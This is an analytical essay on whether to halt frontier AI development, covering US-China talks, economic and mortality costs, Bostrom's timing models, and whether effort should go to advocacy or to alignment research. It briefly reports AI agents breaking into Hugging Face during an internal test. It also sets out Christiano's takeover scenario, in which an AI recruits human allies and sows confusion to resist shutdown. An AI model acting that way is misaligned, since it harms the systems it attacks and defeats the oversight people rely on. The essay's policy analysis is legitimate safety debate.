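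Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. VOA reported in *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) that the channel still wasn't working by mid-November and that senior officials were contacting each other directly.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the summit included this. Even if both militaries follow the agreement, it would not limit how capable companies make their models, because it concerns who decides to use force.

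| What a halt would need | Where America and China stood after Shenzhen |
| --- | --- |
| Warning each other about incidents | Agreed in September; not operating by mid-November |
| Sharing ways to test advanced models | On the agenda for Shenzhen |
| Counting each other's AI chips | No agreement announced |
| Letting inspectors into data centres | No agreement announced |
| Limiting training or research | No agreement announced |

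The US government has said it won't slow down. Bessent told CNBC that America "must stay ahead" and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to continue at the frontier. He also said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, but OpenAI's agents carried out the best-known attack of the year, on Hugging Face. Trump says he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and after the summit he repeated to reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

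Beijing's public position is less blunt. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Chinese state news agency account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In that statement he neither offered nor refused to slow down. A column in Jewish World Review quotes Xi's warning in July against "overstretching the national security concept", and reports fears, from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another way to contain the country.

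American policy gives China reason for that fear. Days before Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft, smuggling and "economic coercion". China's foreign ministry objected to such closed groups. The same cooperation could help enforce a halt, because stopping smugglers takes much the same work as tracking chips. But China would have to be part of the arrangement, which at present appears to be aimed at it.

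There is some evidence that Washington will restrict AI when it sees a threat. Miotti reports that the administration barred foreigners from using Mythos and its weaker version, Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to disable both. So the government can act against one of its leading companies, even at a commercial cost. But the ban was meant to keep the technology from foreigners, and it left Anthropic free to develop more capable models.

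### A deal after a disaster

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI interviewed leading arms-control negotiators and published the result as *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. When Shapira had the brothers on his podcast, he summarised their view as a forecast that there will be no treaty if things continue as they are. Even people who want the U.S. and China to discuss losing control of AI have modest hopes. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wrote before the September talks that "no one should expect" them to produce a treaty.

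Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it by a two-thirds majority. That is a serious obstacle but perhaps not a decisive one. Congress approved the first American–Soviet limits on long-range missiles in 1972 with ordinary majorities in both houses, because President Nixon submitted them as an interim agreement rather than a treaty. A president can also make some deals alone, such as the Iran nuclear deal, but the next president can easily abandon them.

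The Harris brothers instead expect an agreement to come after a disaster. In their example, an AI cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and two million die. Trump then meets Xi directly, and each needs to be sure that the other side stops.

History gives some support to the idea that a crisis can push governments to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations says American–Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Within nine months, the two countries had agreed to set up a hotline and to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The Council also thinks China doubts arms control partly because it has never been through such a crisis.

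The attack on Hugging Face frightened many people but killed nobody, and within about ten weeks the two governments had agreed to open a channel for incidents. That is roughly equivalent to the hotline the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1963, but so far there has been no equivalent of the test ban treaty they signed that year.

Waiting for something worse is an awful strategy, and the Harris brothers, who want enforcement tools ready in advance, don't recommend it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, there may be no disaster large enough to frighten two presidents but small enough for them to survive. Officials might also respond to a disaster such as a blackout with retaliation instead of a summit if they blamed the other country's models, as Bessent already does.

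Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* is more hopeful that persuasion could work without a catastrophe. It takes Harris's position as a sign that other Americans who distrust China will accept agreements with it once they understand AI's risks. But it doubts that narrow deals between otherwise hostile countries will be enough.

The 1963 test ban also shows the limits of a deal made in a hurry. It left out underground tests, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how to inspect for them, and both went on testing underground for decades. The technology for verifying an AI halt isn't ready either, so an emergency deal would probably cover only the largest data centres, not smaller projects or research.

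## What would a halt cost, and could it do more harm than good?

Trump said in November that he wouldn't accept AI rules that destroy trillions of dollars of value. A halt probably would destroy that much, at least on paper. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, ending America's technological lead, risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian rule. They don't quantify any of these drawbacks, but they support the treaty because they consider racing to superintelligence worse.

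### Investors and growth

Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) estimates what investors would lose in a two-year worldwide pause, starting in 2028, that cuts spending on AI training by 90%. Its author owned a lot of AI shares and wanted to know whether to sell some. In the main scenario, the S&P 500 index of large American companies immediately loses 27.8% of its value, or about $20 trillion.

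| Sector | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI companies | 69% | 64% |
| Chipmakers | 56% | 50% |
| AI applications | 44% | 34% |
| Large cloud companies | 34% | 24% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | 12% | 1% |

These losses are large partly because he assumes that investors in 2028 will expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040. In his model, a four-year pause costs only slightly more than a one-year pause (29.6% compared with 27.5%), probably because he also assumes that regulators will keep AI progress at half speed afterwards. A halt with no restart date would presumably cost more, but the model doesn't cover one. The AI sector also loses $840 trillion in the model, more than ten times what the whole market was worth before the pause, so the percentages are unlikely to be accurate to a decimal place.

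A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* objected that the model equates the stock market with the economy. The commenter argued that money that leaves AI shares goes into the next-best investment. This is a good objection, because most of the $20 trillion is profit that investors had hoped for, and the factories and data centres would still exist.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares a "Tool World", where AI only helps people work, with an "Agent World", where it can replace workers and researchers and copy itself. Agent World's economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and was about 3.6 times larger by 2045. A few simulations with explosive growth pull up the average growth advantage. The median advantage was 2.6 points, which, if sustained, would make Agent World's economy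 only about two-thirds larger after twenty years.

Sytsma treats these figures as an upper bound because Agent World assumes someone has solved alignment. Tool World also differs somewhat from the world under MIRI's treaty, which would stop general-purpose tools from improving much. To make up for the lost growth, Tool World would need other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of GDP.

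### Research and freedom

The losses from the research ban are harder to estimate because nobody knows which discoveries it would prevent. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but hope to spare other sciences. That may be difficult because general methods spread to other fields. The transformer began as a way to translate text, and a related design later helped DeepMind's AlphaFold predict the shapes of proteins. A ban on better general-purpose AI in 2017 might have delayed that work without anyone realizing it.

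A halt would also give governments new powers to track chips and researchers, and Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness, and joint control by several countries as safeguards. They also argue that racing carries the greater risk of tyranny, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave control of it with "perhaps 1-10 individuals".

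This argument matters only if alignment might succeed, since no one could use a superintelligence to rule without controlling it. It should appeal more to people who think the chance of extinction is only 10%, since they expect someone to end up with that power. But they could ask for laws on who controls superintelligence instead of a halt.

The treaty's surveillance would affect few people at first, because hardly anyone owns more than 16 AI chips. It would spread if better methods made dangerous AI possible on home computers. Ten years of chip inspections seem less dangerous to freedom than a superintelligence that obeys ten people, but this is much less clear for fifty years of steadily tighter inspections.

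### Deaths during the delay

The largest possible cost is medical. About 60 million people die each year, out of about 8 billion. If a safe superintelligence would end all those deaths at once, the share of humanity that dies in each year of delay is:

60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75%

Each year of delay would therefore have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many people as would die because of it. A 20-year halt would have to reduce the risk by about 15 points, and a 30-year halt, the time Yudkowsky thinks alignment might need, by 22.5.

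This sum includes people born during the halt, who would also die if it ended in extinction. The answer changes if we count only people alive today who would live to benefit. Someone who is 95% sure that a launch today would cause extinction expects 5% of 8 billion people, or 400 million, to survive on average. After a 20-year halt, 6.8 billion of today's people would still be alive, so the risk would have to fall only to 94.1% to give the same expected number of survivors.

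| Extinction risk if launched today | Risk after 20 years must be below |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | Impossible, because even zero risk isn't low enough |
| 20% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 41.2% |
| 95% | 94.1% |

Pessimists give up little by waiting, because they don't expect the cures to arrive. Optimists give up a great deal.

A halt would lead to about as many additional deaths even if the cures arrived slowly. If they took twenty years to reach everyone, 1.2 billion people would die in that time even if superintelligence were launched today. A 20-year halt would delay the cures by another twenty years, and another 1.2 billion would die. Fewer of those deaths would be due to the halt if ordinary medicine improved a lot in the meantime, and the treaty would leave AI for drug discovery legal. The number would also be lower if superintelligence could never prevent most deaths. If it could prevent only a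 fifth of them, a 20-year halt would have to cut the risk by 3 percentage points instead of 15.

### Bostrom's case for speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped persuade many people that AI could cause human extinction. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that people alive today might still do better to build superintelligence fairly soon. Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

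His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years. With it, he assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 more years. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

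But hardly anyone proposes never building it, so he adds the option to wait while research reduces the risk by the same proportion each year. The best time to wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before superintelligence and m₁ (1/1,400) after it. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years. By then the risk is still about 19%. In the model, launching then is still best for today's people, because waiting another year for more research would do them more harm than good.

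The table shows more of the results. In each cell, the first answer weights all future years equally. The second discounts them by 3% a year, so a very long life counts for less.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Now / now | Now / never | Now / never |
| 1% | Now / now | Now / 29 years | 31 years / 93 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 / 11.3 years | 15.5 / 17.4 years |
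| 50% | 2.6 / 2.6 years | 3.9 / 3.9 years | 4.8 / 4.9 years |

(The table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3 years in place of the 31, but that looks like a slip, since the paper's own formula gives 31.)

These results are more favorable to MIRI's position than the paper's reputation suggests. For someone who starts at a 95% risk and expects slow progress, Bostrom's own model recommends a halt of decades. The results are also very sensitive to guesses. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year and the 3% discount, the best wait is 29 years. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, the best wait drops to zero. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

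His later models divide the wait into the time before human-level AI exists and a pause between then and its release. He expects safety research to go fastest during the pause, when researchers can study the finished system. So in these models the best plan is often to get there quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This assumes that people can safely study the system before its release. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test.

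### Whose lives count?

Bostrom acknowledges that his paper leaves out future generations. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this makes the paper dangerous, because policymakers may act on it anyway. He argues that most people care about more than the length and comfort of their own lives. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss.

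Haggstrom also quotes a 2013 estimate in which Bostrom did count future people: cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. On that figure, a 20-year halt that led to 1.2 billion deaths would make up for them by cutting the risk by 12 millionths of a percentage point. The required cut is also small with far fewer future people. If only 80 billion more people would ever live, ten times today's population, extinction would mean the loss of 88 billion lives, and the 20-year halt would have to cut the risk by about 1.4 percentage points, instead of 15 if only people alive today count.

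Even if we count future generations, we don't have to wait until the risk from AI is zero, because other catastrophes could end humanity during a halt. Binder's 2021 essay, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs those dangers against the danger from AI. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. He adds that selfish people should accept even more risk, which is an argument against leaving the decision to a few companies.

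In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse the paper's moral view as the whole truth, but thought its implications were worth working out. He argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people. A commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The reply seems right, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the paper to guide policy.

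Another commenter pointed out that the model includes no outcome worse than death, such as a world in which a few people use an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else forever. Others asked why the model treats superintelligence as the main hope for longer lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but said it had been slow so far.

### Is a 10% risk enough?

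Scher and colleagues say a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, so governments can support a halt without sharing MIRI's near-certainty. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI outperforms people at every task. Extinction was the survey's example, but the phrase covers other disasters too.

A 10% risk easily justifies the economic cost of a halt. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. Stanford GSB (2026) puts American GDP per person at around $86,000, so removing a 10% risk would be worth nearly twelve years of GDP. That is at least four times the cost that Sytsma estimated. Jones was writing about spending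 on safety, but his method also works for a halt.

However, by the same method, deaths during a halt count as a cost. If superintelligence would end all deaths, a year of delay costs 0.75% of $10 million, or $75,000 a person. After about 13 years, the total reaches $1 million, the value of removing a 10% risk. If the halt only reduced the risk from 10% to 5%, its cost would exceed its benefit in less than seven years.

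So a 10% risk could justify a pause of several years even for someone who counts only people alive today and expects enormous benefits from superintelligence, but not a halt of several decades. Justifying the longer halt requires believing that future generations matter a good deal or that superintelligence would prevent far fewer deaths than that person expects. Many people believe at least one of these, and they don't need to be nearly certain of doom to want a long halt.

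The comparison with nuclear safety is weaker than it looks. Regulators can demand that reactors pose only tiny risks partly because there are other ways to make electricity. If Bostrom is right about what superintelligence could do for medicine, refusing it would be more like refusing a risky operation when there is no other treatment.

### How a halt could backfire

The calculations so far assume that the halt works. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Some apply mainly to badly designed pauses. For example, an exemption for national security could move AI research into the military, but MIRI wants no such exemption. Its research ban is also meant to limit the overhang.

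The more serious danger is that careful developers stop and careless ones continue. A secret state project would have no outside evaluators and good reason to hurry. Suppose that superintelligence has a 50% chance of killing everyone if companies build it openly now, but a 90% chance if a secret project builds it. Suppose also that during a halt, a secret project has a 2% chance of succeeding each year. Over twenty years, the chance that one succeeds is:

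1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

That alone creates a 30% risk of extinction. The halt would then beat the open race only if legal developers could get their own risk below about 30% by the end. If the yearly chance were 0.5%, they would only have to get it below about 46%. A secret project would have fewer chips and people, and no published research to copy, so 0.5% may be closer to the truth, at least in the early years. But that depends on inspectors finding the larger projects.

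Bostrom thinks a loosely enforced halt would leave development to the least cooperative states, while a tightly enforced one would make a permanent ban or a global tyranny more likely. He prefers that a company in the lead slow down and use up its advantage. He also thinks America and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle. Both pauses would be easier to end than MIRI's treaty, but too short for someone who thinks alignment needs thirty years.

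A halt could also cause a recession that makes countries more hostile to each other. It would leave people exposed to today's AI without better systems that might protect them. For instance, hackers could keep using the models they had already downloaded while defenders waited for stronger ones.

Even a failed campaign for a halt might do harm, because people who ignore the warnings and then see no catastrophe may trust the next warning less. There is little sign of this yet. GPT-4's successors caused no catastrophe in the three years after the 2023 open letter, but more people inside the AI companies were asking for a slowdown in 2026 than before.

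Bostrom also worries that calls for a pause will provoke the industry to fight back, but it may do so even without them. In *AI #156 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin's complaint that a political fund linked to OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the software company Palantir was spending heavily against Alex Bores. Bores wanted independent safety tests and incident reports rather than a halt, and Calvin calls his AI proposals moderate.

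## Should effort go to a halt or to alignment research?

A campaign for a halt uses money and people that could go to alignment research. No donor controls all the money or all the people, so the practical question is whether the next dollar or year of work would do more good in the campaign or in the research. Pessimism about AI only partly settles that question.

### A small model

Let s be the chance that humanity survives without a halt, h the chance that it survives with one, and q the chance that a halt happens. The overall chance of survival is:

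q × h + (1 − q) × s

If some amount of advocacy raises q by a, survival goes up by a(h − s). If the same amount of research raises s by b, survival goes up by b(1 − q), because raising s helps only if there is no halt. Advocacy is the better choice if:

a > b × (1 − q) / (h − s)

Suppose a halt has a 5% chance of happening and would give humanity an 80% chance of survival.

| Chance of survival without a halt | Advocacy wins if a is more than |
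| --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.2 × b |
| 30% | 1.9 × b |
| 60% | 4.75 × b |
| 75% | 19 × b |

Going from despair (2%) to mild optimism (60%) raises the bar about fourfold. People can easily disagree by more than that about what lobbying or research achieves. If one donor thinks a million dollars of lobbying would raise the chance of a halt by a tenth of a percentage point, and another thinks a thousandth of a point, their estimates differ a hundredfold, and they might fund different things even if they are equally frightened.

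Pessimism can also change b, because people who think survival is very unlikely usually think research won't help much. Suppose a large grant could double either the odds of a halt or the odds of surviving without one. For someone who puts s at 2%, the grant adds 3.5 percentage points to the overall chance of survival if it goes to advocacy and 1.8 if it goes to research. For someone who puts s at 60%, it adds 0.9 points if it goes to advocacy and 14 if it goes to research. The gains are equal when s is about 4%. There's no particular reason to think that doubling each would take the same size of grant, but if it did, only someone about as pessimistic as MIRI should choose advocacy.

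The 80% estimate for h is also generous. If governments couldn't end a halt safely, or a secret project overtook it, h might be 30%. The pessimist's bar would then rise from 1.2b to 3.4b. On the optimist's estimates, the halt would lower the chance of survival, so the optimist should oppose it.

### MIRI and Amodei

MIRI says that "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe, and it expects very little from research done in a race. Soares was one of the first people to use the term "AI alignment", in 2014, and spent the next decade on the technical problem. In Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), he compares the companies' safety teams to alchemists who fit their laboratory with fume hoods, which help but don't make the potion of immortality work.

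Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he once asked MIRI why he should give it a grant instead of better-connected groups, and the answer was "moral clarity". He says MIRI thinks the usual mix of company transparency and safety research is like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid.

If b is almost zero, advocacy can be the better use of effort even when it has little chance of success. That fits MIRI's description of its policy work as very unlikely to save anyone. But MIRI is then comparing two very small numbers that nobody has measured, and it could be right about alignment and still not know which is larger.

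Amodei thinks b could be large. He writes that the risks of AI will never be precisely zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz, who quotes this, complains that Amodei asserts the claim without arguing for it, and says it is the only way to justify Anthropic's strategy. If Amodei is right, research and careful engineering are an excellent use of money; otherwise, Anthropic is spending heavily to get closer to the disaster.

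### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover, he means that AI systems are in charge as humans are now, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He says that no quantitative model supports his estimate of about 50% for the fastest path, and that someone else might say 10% or 90%.

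He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but takeover need not mean extinction, so the chance of survival he gives the fastest path is probably at least 50%. At that level, advocacy for a full halt would have to raise q more than three times as much as research raises s.

Christiano doesn't want people to choose between a halt and alignment research. He calls current alignment fixes "promising but partial" and says developers may need to slow down or stop. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks better grading and fixes for cheating will help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving one another. A slowdown would give people more time to check that solution, so it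 could raise the chance of survival without being a halt in MIRI's sense.

He wants to start early partly because a late shutdown might fail. A capable AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, people might not know whether they were seeing an AI out of control or, in his words, "a government abusing AI" (Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He also doesn't expect progress to slow by itself in time. He told the audience that there was "really no evidence" of a slowdown in the next four years (BetaKit (2026), *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*).

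Christiano says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. If a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal that work and race ahead. His most specific request is therefore that the companies stop improving their training algorithms "right now", until their security is better. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano expects the security repairs to take at least months, possibly six to twelve. He admits that few people share his view, but says a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

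This pause would need the agreement of two companies, whereas a treaty would need that of two superpowers, so the same effort might achieve more. But the pause would end long before MIRI expects anyone to have solved alignment. Security work doesn't align a model, but it would be useful to both camps, because a company that wants to stop needs it and so does a government that wants a halt to last.

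### Does asking for a shutdown discredit smaller requests?

Some people who fear AI worry that calls for a shutdown make everyone in the field look extreme, so that officials also reject modest measures such as safety tests. In the model, advocacy would then raise q, the chance of a halt, but lower s, the chance of survival without one. Suppose a campaign raises q by one percentage point. For someone who puts s at 60%, the campaign does more harm than good if it lowers s by more than 0.21 points. For someone who puts s at 2%, it would have to lower s by more than 0.82 points, about two-fifths of its starting value. This is one reason moderates worry about credibility much more than MIRI does.

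Alexander says each side also believes its own message is better public relations. Moderates think caution keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and officials. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases and would respond to a plain warning.

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares argues against campaigning on job losses or AI-assisted terrorism if your real fear is extinction. He writes that people notice when an argument isn't your real one, and that a law against deepfakes wouldn't stop superintelligence. He recalls a dinner where people concerned about AI brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that he feared something far worse, self-improving AI that could exist within three years and might wipe everyone out.

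That's a good argument against hiding your views, but it doesn't apply to most moderates. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% and asks for safety tests is being honest. Soares also says that years of talk about bioterrorism haven't produced anything that would prevent superintelligence, but years of talk about extinction haven't done so either so far.

He cites former officials' praise for the book as a sign that plain speaking works. One of them, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, doubts that AI is heading towards human extinction but thinks the book's proposals for "global guardrails and risk mitigation" deserve serious consideration. An extreme message seems to have made milder measures more attractive to him. But publishers don't quote the officials who stopped reading, so we can't tell from this praise how officials usually respond.

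Campaigners for a slowdown are also still arguing about what to ask for. In *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026), Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who left the UK's AI Security Institute to speak freely, discusses whether calling for a pause in 2023 was a mistake, and the idea of building a "speed dial" instead of a "pause button".

Failed predictions could damage the credibility of people worried about AI more than an extreme request would. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz warns that if 2027 passes without disaster, some people will call everyone who thought one possible "discredited". He accepts that people who were worried should lose some credibility, but not much.

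A simple calculation supports him. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally. One says there is a 10% chance of a takeover next year, as Christiano roughly does, and the other says 1%. If the year passes safely, your confidence that the first forecaster is the better one should fall from 50% to:

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%

If the first forecaster had said 50%, the probability that she is right should fall to about 34%, and if she had said 95%, to about 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain about what would happen if someone built superintelligence, so a year in which nobody builds it is almost no evidence about whether they are right. Voters may not make that distinction, though. A campaign that gives dates risks its reputation more than one that makes only conditional predictions.

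### What has either one changed?

Advocacy has won attention. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026. Legislators in Washington and London have since written bills to ban superintelligence, and campaigners certainly influenced the British one, which ControlAI drafted. But no government has limited frontier training because of this advocacy.

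It's also hard to separate the campaign's influence from that of the news. To explain why he changed his mind about slowing down, Amodei cited recent events, including the attack on Hugging Face, not MIRI's arguments. Years of advocacy may have helped people understand that attack when it happened, but nobody can say how much.

Alignment research has better measured results than any campaign for a halt, but only on weak models. Anthropic's automated researchers reduced ten known kinds of misbehaviour. Such research raises the chance of survival only if these fixes lead to ones that work on much stronger systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that alignment isn't keeping pace with capabilities, according to *AI #185*.

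Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. His new nonprofit, Resolution, is therefore trying several neglected ideas at once. If five approaches each had a 20% chance of working and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be:

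1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If only one alignment approach has to work, that would be a good reason to fund many, even if each will probably fail. But they might all fail for the same reason, and someone would still have to recognise the one that worked before relying on it.

### How each kind of work helps the other

Some of the best evidence for slowing down comes from researchers. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, and Mowshowitz lists it among the things that changed Christiano's mind. A career in research can also make someone a much more effective advocate. Christiano's warning made news partly because of his research record.

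Advocacy also brings people into research. Yudkowsky spent years writing a Harry Potter fan fiction to teach readers to reason better. Alexander, who had doubted that this was a good use of Yudkowsky's time, now guesses that it drew in young scientists who would have cost billions of dollars to hire. The figure is partly a joke about AI salaries, but he says he still meets students at MIT who privately credit the story for their careers in AI safety.

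*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists three things that safe development depends on: learning to build more capable AI safely, judging how risky it is, and being able to restrain its development. The first reduces how often people need to stop, and they need the second to know when to stop. A donor who funds only restraint may get a halt that officials don't know when to end, and funding only research may leave nobody able to act on a clear warning.

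People also can't move between the two kinds of work as easily as money can. A mathematician may make a bad lobbyist, and a former diplomat probably won't discover a new way to train models. Two people with the same view of AI can therefore be right to choose different work.

Halt advocates would still fund a lot of research under a treaty. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that Soares wants to stop training general-purpose systems and work on narrow ones instead, for uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. Yudkowsky wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that he might make one exception to his moratorium, for AI trained only on problems in biology. A halt would also need research on chip monitoring, human intelligence enhancement and the alignment of existing models.

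The model shows why someone might refuse to fund an alignment project today but fund it after a treaty. Suppose the project needs thirty years, so it helps only if there is a halt, in which case it raises the chance of survival by c. If the chance of a halt is 5%, funding the project now raises the chance of survival by 0.05 × c. Once a halt is certain to last, the gain is c, or twenty times as much. MIRI's priorities could therefore reverse quickly if a treaty secured a lasting halt.

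One reason to keep some slow, theoretical alignment research going while campaigning for a halt is that governments can't train experienced researchers quickly. If every alignment researcher became a campaigner and the campaign succeeded, hardly anyone would be ready to do the work needed to end the halt.
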